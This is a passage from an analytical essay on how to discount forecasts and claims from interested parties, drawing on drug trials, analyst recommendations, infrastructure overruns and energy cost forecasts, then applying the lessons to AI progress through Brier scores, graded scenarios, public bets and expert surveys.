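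These gaps are smaller than the one in Goldman's example of cancer-drug research, where 95 per cent of company-sponsored studies and 62 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored ones avoided unfavourable conclusions, a ratio of 1.53. Someone who took that example as typical of medicine would overestimate the usual gap.

A careful reader would probably not notice anything wrong with a sponsored trial. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well researchers assigned patients at random, followed them up or reported all the outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often. A company can also run a flawless trial on a question it expects to favor its drug, such as whether the drug works better than a weak rival.

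A reader can't work out from the ratio of 1.27 alone how much to discount a sponsored result. Suppose half of all new drugs are better than the treatments they are tested against, and independent trials give favourable results for 90 per cent of the better drugs and 30 per cent of the rest. After a favourable independent trial, a reader can be 75 per cent confident that the drug is better. With a ratio of 1.27, sponsored trials are favourable 76 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for independent trials. If sponsors test the same mix of drugs, and all their extra favourable results come from drugs that are no better, the reader's confidence after a favourable sponsored trial falls to 59 per cent. If sponsors run their trials just as honestly but pick better drugs to test, it rises to 91 per cent.

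Cochrane attributes the gap to an industry bias that standard checks don't detect. The main weakness of the evidence is that sponsors chose what to test, so some of the gap may exist because their drugs were better.

The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The comparison includes no trials without industry funding, and widely cited trials are probably more successful than most. Still, if nine in ten results are favourable, another favourable result should change a reader's mind very little, and an unfavourable one deserves attention.

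### Analysts whose banks had sold the shares

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the lead underwriter manages the sale. The bank also employs analysts who advise investors on what to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) describes how analysts who helped attract underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of other analysts. They therefore had a reason to praise their bank's clients. They may also have known more about those clients, because underwriters examine a company closely before selling its shares.

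Shares that underwriters recommend should do better than shares that other banks recommend if the underwriters' private information matters more than their stake, and worse if the stake matters more.

Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, and found 214 "buy" recommendations made within a year of the companies going public. Lead underwriters made 112 of these, and other firms made 102. The table shows returns relative to companies of similar size.

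| Period | Underwriter recommends | Another firm recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From then to three months later | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| From then to a year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |
| The same year, median company | −11.6% | +3.5% |

Underwriters' recommendations tended to come after a share had fallen, when the company most needed help. A year later, shares recommended by their own underwriters trailed those recommended by other firms by an average of 18.4 percentage points. Allowing for company size, timing and industry reduced the gap to 15.5 points. Differences in skill don't explain it, because for 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the shares they recommended did better when another bank had handled the sale.

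Investors seem to have discounted underwriters' advice, but by too little. Shares rose 1.7 points less when the underwriter recommended them than when someone else did. That difference could have been due to chance, but a year later the gap was more than ten times as large. Participants in laboratory games make the same mistake when they don't infer enough from a sender's silence.

The averages can mislead an investor who has only one recommendation to judge. In the year after the recommendation, 41 per cent of the shares that underwriters recommended beat similar companies, compared with 51 per cent of those recommended by others. Knowing who made a recommendation therefore helped rather little in judging any single share, although it helped a lot across a hundred.

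The study's main weakness is that it covers only two years of a market in which returns vary enormously, and the 15.5-point gap only just reached statistical significance. The comparison group also had interests of its own. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter*, point out that a bank with no current business from a company may hope to win some later. If analysts at such banks also slanted their advice, the gap understates the bias.

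*Conflict or Credibility* defends the analysts by arguing that favourable research from an underwriter was a credible way to pass on good inside information, which the law on share sales made risky to state openly. That may have happened in some cases, but if it had been the main effect, the shares underwriters recommended shouldn't have trailed the market over the following year.

The analysts may have believed their own recommendations. A company may hire the bank that already thinks most highly of it, and analysts may grow attached to companies they helped bring to market. Michaely and Womack asked 31 finance professionals whether strategy or the company's choice of bank better explained the results. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose strategy, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, even though that answer reflected badly on their own trade. But the questionnaire offered only those two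 explanations, leaving out attachment, and the respondents may have been repeating what they had read in the press.

### Cost forecasts for railways, bridges and roads

Promoters of a new railway want the government to believe it will be cheap, and its final cost eventually shows whether they were right. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects from 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. They compared the estimate available at the time of the decision to build with the cost at completion, adjusted for inflation, because they had no disinterested forecasts to use instead.

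Eighty-six per cent of projects cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 28 per cent overall, 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads. Forecasts had not improved over 70 years.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that lying best explains the underestimated costs. If forecasters made only honest mistakes, they argue, overestimates would be about as common as underestimates, and a profession that was merely too hopeful would have learned from decades of overruns. They also cite interviews by Martin Wachs in which American planners, engineers and economists said they had "cooked" forecasts to get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimate and raised its passenger forecast to satisfy a local politician. But Wachs studied only a few projects and considered most of his evidence circumstantial. Flyvbjerg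 and colleagues accept that they have not conclusively proved that lying is the main cause.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that honest forecasts can produce the same pattern. In a hypothetical set of 300 possible projects, each would cost 100 million. Honest estimators put a third of them at 80 million, a third at 100 million and a third at 120 million, so their average estimate is right. If the government builds only the 100 projects that look cheapest, each will cost 25 per cent more than forecast. If it builds the 200 that look cheapest, the average overrun will be 12.5 per cent. The overestimated projects never get built, so nobody discovers those errors.

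In their general version, X is a project's true value and Y is its forecast value. Forecasts are unbiased across all candidates, so Y − X averages zero. But if a higher Y makes a project more likely to go ahead, the average is positive among the projects that do. This average overestimate grows as the selection becomes stricter. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Under fairly general conditions, choosing by forecast is still better than choosing at random, because the selected projects are worth more on average than the rest.

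Selection could also explain why railways overrun more than roads. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that American road money is mostly allocated by formula, while rail projects more often have to win a vote, which gives their promoters more reason to understate costs. But stiffer competition would produce larger overruns even among honest forecasters, so the difference doesn't show which explanation is right. It is harder to explain by selection why overruns haven't shrunk over time, since better methods should have made estimates less noisy and so reduced overruns.

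Eliasson and Fosgerau don't deny that promoters sometimes lie. Measuring how much of the cost overrun comes from lying would require the true costs of rejected projects, which don't exist because those projects were never built.

The size of the overrun also depends on which forecast it is measured against. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed 292 Swedish projects through successive national plans. Estimates rose by an average of 28 per cent from early to late planning, but only by about 7 per cent between the final go-ahead and completion. Most projects changed little in cost, while a minority became far more expensive. The final estimates look fairly honest, but Sweden rarely cancels a project once it has entered the plan, so the early estimate may be the one that determines whether it is built. Eliasson works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which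 draws up the plans, and so has a stake in how accurate they look.

Promoters can mislead investors without stating a false figure. In the prospectus for its 1987 public share offering, the company behind the Channel Tunnel described 10 per cent as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain that the estimate was the cost if everything went to plan, and that investors could easily take it for the average outcome.

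The main weakness of the 258-project sample is that it includes only projects with usable records. Managers of the worst projects had reason to withhold theirs, so the true average overrun may be higher than 28 per cent. In *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018) accuse some of their critics of using inconsistent starting points and leaving out extreme cases, which can make overruns look smaller.

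### Energy costs that fell faster than experts expected

In energy, discounting every hopeful forecast from people who work on a technology would have made many forecasts less accurate, though a listener might adopt that rule after reading about railways.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts made in various earlier years for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates and ranges. The rest came from two simple models that extend past trends. Wright's law assumes that cost falls by the same fraction every time total production doubles. If that fraction is 20 per cent, three doublings leave the cost at 0.8³, or about 51 per cent of its starting level. Moore's law assumes that cost falls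 by the same fraction every year.

The models did better overall than the experts. But Meng and colleagues found that both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, probably because new policies and market changes transformed the energy sector. In forecasts of ten technologies for 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did. Other reviews also suggest that experts are overconfident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the true value falls outside experts' ranges too often.

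Many energy specialists presumably have something to gain from optimism about their own technology, but their cost forecasts were too pessimistic. Their stakes may have been weak, or they may have been cautious because they knew how many problems remained. The study covers few technologies and didn't separate experts with large stakes from those with small ones, so it can't measure the effect of a stake. In an announcement from the climate research centre CMCC, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, warns that the results come from one period and from technologies whose costs are correlated. If one policy made both solar panels and batteries cheaper, they aren't two independent tests.

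### Tests that separate a lie from a sincere belief

A motivated believer's claim can deserve the same discount as a liar's, but the difference matters when the listener looks for better evidence. Checking what people say in private or how they invest their own money may reveal a liar's real opinion, but it won't uncover a different opinion in someone who sincerely believes the claim.

In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar compared analysts' recommendations with the same analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Small investors tend to follow recommendations literally, while large institutions discount them and focus more on the forecasts. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both, while one who wants to attract small investors without misleading the professionals should be too optimistic only in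 recommendations.

They found the second pattern among analysts whose banks had underwriting ties to the company. These analysts gave more favourable recommendations than other analysts but less optimistic earnings forecasts. Sincere enthusiasm doesn't easily explain that combination. The low forecasts may not reveal what the analysts really thought either, because company managers like to announce earnings that beat a forecast. An analyst could therefore please the same client with a high recommendation and a low forecast. Whether or not the forecasts were sincere, the analysts were acting strategically.

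In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong used bankers' own home purchases to test their sincerity. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Critics later suggested that the people who did this knew house prices were about to fall. If so, they should have avoided buying expensive homes, and some should have sold the homes they had.

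The researchers traced the property dealings of 400 mid-level managers in the business and compared them with those of equally large groups of lawyers and of financial analysts who didn't cover housing companies. The managers were no more cautious with their own homes than the others. Some groups of managers bought more property during the boom, and their housing investments did worse on average. The managers seem to have believed in the market they were selling.

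That result clears them of one kind of dishonesty, but it does not make their testimony more accurate. An investor in 2006 who learned that a mortgage banker had just bought a second house would have had good evidence that the banker was sincere, but would have been wrong to rely on the banker's testimony. The main weakness of the test is that people also buy homes to live in, so someone who expected prices to fall might still have moved for a school. The test also does not show what the most senior executives believed.

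Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate applied similar reasoning to chief executives in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005). Companies often pay executives partly in options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose an executive can buy at $10 when the shares trade at $25. He has good reason to take the $15 profit now and spread it across other investments, because his salary and reputation already depend on the company. If he holds the option until it is about to expire, he probably expects the share price to keep rising.

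Malmendier and Tate studied large American companies and classified executives who repeatedly held options too long as overconfident. Those executives' investment spending depended more on how much cash their companies had than other executives' did, as one would expect if they thought outside investors undervalued their shares and so disliked raising money from them. Inside information could also lead an executive to hold options, but these executives generally earned no more by waiting than they would have by investing the money in a broad share index. Some may have held on because selling would have alarmed investors, which the records can't rule out for any particular executive.

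The three tests support different accounts of interested parties. The analysts seem to have said things they didn't believe, while many of the mortgage managers and chief executives seem to have been sincere. Laboratory evidence that people persuade themselves in order to persuade others makes this apparent sincerity less surprising.

### Distance from the work

Motives aside, some people are more certain than others because they don't see how a result was produced. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, proposed this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of how engineers learned to guide nuclear missiles. He plotted people's uncertainty against their distance from the production of knowledge. Uncertainty is high among the people who do the work, because they know which assumptions and shortcuts it depends on. It falls among people who are committed to the technology but only use the results,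 and rises again among outsiders who distrust the programme or support a rival. MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough".

His evidence came from interviews and documents. Guidance specialists could describe sources of error that managers and officials who relied on the missiles barely considered. Some of the strongest doubts about accuracy came from supporters of bombers, which competed with missiles for money.

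MacKenzie offered the curve as a sketch. He didn't measure anyone's uncertainty on a scale, and he studied a secretive field in which nobody could run the decisive test, a nuclear war. The curve also doesn't show whose level of certainty was right. An engineer who worries about every component may underestimate how well the whole system works. Myanna Lahsen, who did fieldwork among climate modellers mainly in the 1990s, found that people who build models can also become too attached to them, and that they often use one another's work. That makes them hard to place on the curve, and the same would be true of someone who trains one part of an AI model and relies on colleagues for the rest.

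### What carries over to AI

The winner's curse carries over best, because it follows from arithmetic rather than from the habits of railway planners. Suppose an AI laboratory tries 20 ideas in small experiments and spends heavily on the one that looks most promising. Even if it measures all 20 honestly, the winner will usually do worse at full scale than the small experiment suggested, because good luck helped it win. Outsiders who hear only about the winner should expect some disappointment and shouldn't take it as proof that anyone lied. A critic who tries 20 puzzles on a chatbot and publishes its worst failure has the same problem, because the chatbot will probably do better when someone repeats the puzzle.

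The overrun record applies most directly to data centres, which are large construction projects that can be delayed by late power lines, permits or suppliers. But the 258-project sample included too few private projects to show whether companies estimate costs better than governments do. An average overrun of 28 per cent is therefore a reasonable starting point for a data centre's budget until figures for data centres are available. It can't be used to predict how capable the models trained there will be.

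Sponsored drug trials resemble the benchmark results that companies publish about their own models, because in both cases the company chooses the test, and a sound procedure doesn't remove the effect of that choice. The ratio of 1.27 for drug trials can't be applied to AI benchmarks, however. Drug trials follow a fairly standard form and often have independent counterparts, while an AI company may be the only one able to test an unreleased model. Once the model is on sale, outsiders can test it within days, much sooner than anyone can check a railway budget. Companies therefore have more to lose by exaggerating what a released model can do than what its successor will do in five years.

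Private investments can help to show whether AI insiders believe what they say. The example of the mortgage managers is a reason not to conclude that the insiders are also right, because those who hold all their shares may be as sincere as the managers were, and as wrong. The certainty trough is a reason to ask the people who run the experiments as well as the executives who present them, although many heads of AI laboratories have done both jobs and don't clearly belong to either group.

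The energy forecasts are a reason not to assume that insiders always overstate progress. Anyone who automatically treated the specialists' hopes for cheaper energy as too optimistic would have made a less accurate forecast than the specialists did. But the specialists' error doesn't show that AI researchers are too cautious now, since cheaper energy equipment and more capable software may depend on different things.

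Most of these records concern people who were selling something. Nobody in them made a living by predicting that a drug, a share or a bridge would fail, so the records can't show whether professional sceptics exaggerate more or less than promoters do. To find out, a listener would have to score both groups' predictions.

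## Scored forecasts and expert surveys

Promoters and sceptics both make predictions about AI, so a listener could score the two groups by the same rules, but many of their best-known statements cannot be scored.

### What makes a past claim scorable

A listener can score a claim if it names a date and an outcome that people on both sides would recognise. A stated probability helps too, because "likely" can mean 55 per cent to one speaker and 95 per cent to another. The listener should also decide which of a speaker's claims to count before finding out how they turned out.

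R&D World quotes Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, as saying he is "70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI. No observation could show that this precise-sounding figure should have been 40%. In the same article, Gary Marcus, a critic of AI scaling, argues that the scaling trend has already begun to fade. He points to two disappointing models but names no result that would prove him wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by a writer who expects slow progress, is easier to test because it sets a deadline. But people could still disagree at the deadline about whether its prediction that AI will not be "meaningfully self-improving" came true.

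Armstrong and Sotala advise readers to restate a vague claim as the most reasonable version that can be checked (*How We’re Predicting AI*, 2012). They warn against using this to overstate an opponent's claim or understate one's own.

A subtler problem arises when people select a forecaster's record after seeing how the forecasts turned out. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a blog post describing how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right, and lists exceptions such as American chip export controls, which came in 2022 instead of 2024. The post may deserve its fame, but it became famous because it came true. If 100 people had published such forecasts, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing that well by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is 99.4 per cent. Kokotajlo's next set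 of predictions is a fairer test, because people were already watching when he made them.

### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome *o* counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose 6 of 10 events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 90 per cent chance scores (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10, or 0.33. One who gave each a 60 per cent chance scores (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10, or 0.24. A person who knows nothing can always score 0.25 by saying 50 per cent every time, so the first forecaster did worse than that person and the second did only slightly better. To do much better, a forecaster has to distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. Giving 90 per cent to the six that happen and 10 per cent to the other four scores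 0.01.

A forecaster can't expect to improve her Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating. If she believes the chance is *p* and says *q*, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. Executives and columnists usually can gain by exaggerating, since their rewards depend more on attention than on accuracy.

Scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have said every month for ten years that AGI had a 1 per cent chance of arriving by the next month, and would have scored 0.0001 each time it failed to arrive.

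### Weighting a thin record

Track-record weighting means giving a speaker's new claims weight according to how earlier, checkable claims turned out. If an executive got three of ten dated predictions right, his raw hit rate is 30 per cent, but ten predictions are too few to take that figure literally. One remedy is to start from a Beta(2,2) distribution, which amounts to adding four imaginary predictions, two right and two wrong. After *s* successes in *n* predictions,

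expected hit rate = (2 + s) ÷ (4 + n)

The executive's expected hit rate is therefore 5/14, or about 36 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If he had got 30 of 100 predictions right, the expected rate would be 31 per cent, because the starting assumption affects the estimate less when the record is longer. If he had made only one prediction and it had come true, the expected rate would be 60 per cent instead of 100.

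A speaker who is usually wrong can still provide useful evidence. Suppose that 36 per cent of the bold claims the executive endorses come true, compared with 20 per cent of equally bold claims that nobody in particular endorses. The executive's endorsement then raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.56, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. A sceptic who denies every bold claim will be right 80 per cent of the time, but the denials have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they do not change the odds. Comparing only the hit rates would make the sceptic look like the better guide.

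### What happened to older technology forecasts

Checking old forecasts takes a lot of work. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes one such study, apparently the retrospective that Carie Mullins published in 2012. The study's reviewers accepted a forecast only if it named a technology, an event and a time frame, and was specific enough to check against later evidence. "Robotics will become more important" would fail, because almost anything could confirm it. The reviewers used 2,016 documents to determine whether the predicted events had happened.

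Mullins also worked on a related paper, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues' *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), which tested nine features of forecasts. Only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Shorter-term forecasts did better, and so did forecasts made with quantitative methods, such as extending a trend. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the largest number of events that eventually happened, so the researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. An executive who says that AI will do a job "within two years" may therefore deserve more trust about whether AI will do the job than about when.

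Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, which is evidence against the assumption that technology forecasters always promise too much. Computing and robotics forecasts did better than others, though the reason was unclear from the data. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar pattern in 100 predictions made in 1967 about the rest of the century. Fewer than half came true in time, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication did.

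Forecasts of human-level AI have a much worse history. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when it would arrive, and experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put its arrival 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes a researcher's work sound relevant but is unlikely to be checked during the researcher's career. The predictions gave little support to a rival theory, that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test it fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

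Armstrong and Sotala blame a lack of feedback. People's judgement improves when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. But their data have a weakness, because people who publish a date may be unusually hopeful. The database counts a 1970s survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie as one prediction, although it covered dozens of researchers, most of whom apparently expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014. The resemblance to failed predictions also doesn't prove that the later ones are wrong, since someone who says "twenty years" every year will eventually be right.

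### Ninety per cent of the code

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made one of the most disputed short-term forecasts about AI. On 10 March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, transcript, 2025). He gave timeframes and a percentage but didn't say whose code he meant.

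If Amodei meant everyone's code, his forecast failed badly. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* called it nowhere near reality. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. That grade adds little evidence because it rested on Claude's summary of industry surveys.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* reads the forecast more generously, as applying only to Anthropic, and still judges it false after seven months. The author estimated that AI was writing about 50 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared code base, and 90 per cent on a minority of teams. By then Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood's estimate also has weaknesses,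 since it relied partly on private conversations and the author had expected the forecast to fail.

Later figures from inside the company conflict. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool, that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 per cent as of May 2026. Cherny may have counted differently or spoken loosely. The official figure is easier to believe because it is more specific and less flattering. Anthropic would probably have said "more than 90" if it had reached 90 per cent, so it may still not have met Amodei's threshold 14 months after he spoke.

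Amodei gave no probability, so anyone scoring him has to supply one. Redwood takes "three to six months" to mean about a 65 per cent chance within six months. Because the prediction failed, that gives a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42. Redwood's author reckons that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, which means giving slightly more than twice the probability to what happened. Amodei implicitly gave failure a 35 per cent chance, so the author must have given it slightly more than 70 per cent. The twelve-month prediction is harder to fault, because Amodei only said "may". If that means 50 per cent, the prediction scores 0.25 whatever happened.

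Amodei's forecast was much too early, but he was right that a very large change was coming. According to Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025 and then rose by more than 75 percentage points in about 15 months. A listener who dismissed the forecast as salesmanship could have been more wrong than one who believed it. Redwood's author was troubled less by the miss than by the failure to admit it. He puts little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, but believes specific claims in Anthropic's formal reports because more people check them.

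In the same conversation, Amodei said that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years, and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". If that happens by March 2029, his forecast will score between 0.04 and 0.09; if it doesn't, between 0.49 and 0.64. Because he gave a probability, people won't have to guess how sure he was, though they will probably argue about what counts as matching a Nobel laureate.

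### A scenario that its authors graded

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that adding detail makes a story more useful but less likely to come true as written. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

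Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, then checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 against events. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that events moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It doesn't use Brier scores, because the scenario gave no probabilities.

Results for individual predictions varied widely around that average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. The best score reached 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. But the company's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a full year, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

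The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so the mean of all 15 is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent. The project averaged within each category first, to stop computing power from dominating. It also admits an error in a graph it had published. The time horizons of AI systems were growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind it.

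People who warn that AI is moving fast have a reason to report that it is on schedule, so a headline figure of 65 per cent is mildly against the authors' interest. It is only mildly so because admitting misses also earns them a reputation for candour, and readers would have noticed the misses anyway. Most of the scenario's descriptions of events also scored well, but these scores are weaker evidence, since the authors concede that one long passage was already true when they published it.

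### A sceptic's forecast and some public bets

In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus rejected the claim in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* and tried to get Musk to bet on it. *2025 in AI predictions* later graded the prediction "mostly false", noting that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. If "probably" meant 60 per cent and the prediction is counted as false, Musk's Brier score is 0.36, compared with 0.0025 for a sceptic who gave the claim 5 per cent (lower is better).

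Marcus was right, but the question was easy. Anyone who gave Musk's claim a 10 per cent chance scored 0.01, including many people who expected rapid progress. The result is therefore good evidence about Musk's forecasts but very weak evidence about whether AI scaling is running out.

Bets are supposed to make people more careful, because being wrong costs money. Marcus made one around the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Under the terms in their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a panel of judges will decide whether AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If they can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

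The odds show more about what Brundage believes than about what Marcus believes. On money alone, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks the chance of success is above 20/22, or 91 per cent. Marcus should take it if he thinks the chance is any lower, so he could accept even if he thought AI would probably succeed. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, Brundage would need to give each one about an 89 per cent chance to be 91 per cent sure that AI would do at least eight. They aren't independent, though, because a much better model would help with most of them.

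In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000. He may have thought they were wrong, valued the publicity for his views, or minded losing the money less because it would go to charity.

An unaccepted bet is even harder to interpret. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe how supporters raised an earlier wager against Musk to $500,000 and heard nothing from him. But he had reasons to ignore the offer whether or not he believed his own forecast, since $500,000 means little to him and a reply would have given his critics more attention.

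A bet can also test something other than what it seems to. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, against $25,000 from Marcus (a different Marcus). These odds imply a probability of one in six. A crash requires at least two of three conditions, one of which is that OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion. At the rate of sales it had reached by the end of 2025, OpenAI could lose 90 per cent of its revenue and still exceed that threshold. Remmelt could lose the bet even if the AI market slowed sharply.

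### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Giving everybody the same questions is one way to address the problem of easy questions. In a survey run by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened. The starting scores below include those of o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

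| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer-security contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
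| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were volunteers, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were too optimistic about fixing bugs and expected far more public concern than there was, but even this group underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, which explains only part of the error.

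The forecasters' mistake about computer security shows the risk of giving incentives too much weight. Many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because high scores would suggest that the models were dangerous and attract scrutiny. The companies had that incentive, but scores still rose to 82 per cent.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official danger ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance for computer security, 65 per cent for AI acting on its own and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, and OpenAI decided the outcomes because it sets the ratings. It also dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast could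 not be scored.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder predictions about benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. We therefore can't tell from the survey which group has the right date. Some people in the two groups agree about how fast scores will rise but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and another AI researcher, Ege Erdil. Erdil expects human-level AI to take decades, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

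### Surveys of experts, and panels that were too slow

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), from the research group AI Impacts. It covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the same question had produced a date of 2060. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, respondents gave a combined date of 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify and suggests that many answers depended on the wording.

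None of those dates has arrived, but some of the smaller predictions can already be checked. In the 2022 survey, researchers typically expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs by about 2027, but chatbots were doing it by 2023.

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is compatible with years of large gains that stop short of AGI, or with AGI arriving through scaling plus a new idea, though critics cite it as evidence that progress is reaching a limit. The question also had no deadline, so nobody can score the answers. Academics have a stake too, since few can afford the largest training runs and many seek grants for other methods.

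Splitting answers by employer might show how much such stakes matter. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, comes closest to doing this, with a panel of experts it began surveying in 2025. In its first results, the typical expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. But the institute found no systematic differences among computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. This suggests that working in industry doesn't by itself make someone much more hopeful. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because "industry" includes firms that only buy AI, and the company heads differ from everyone else in their knowledge as well as their financial stakes.

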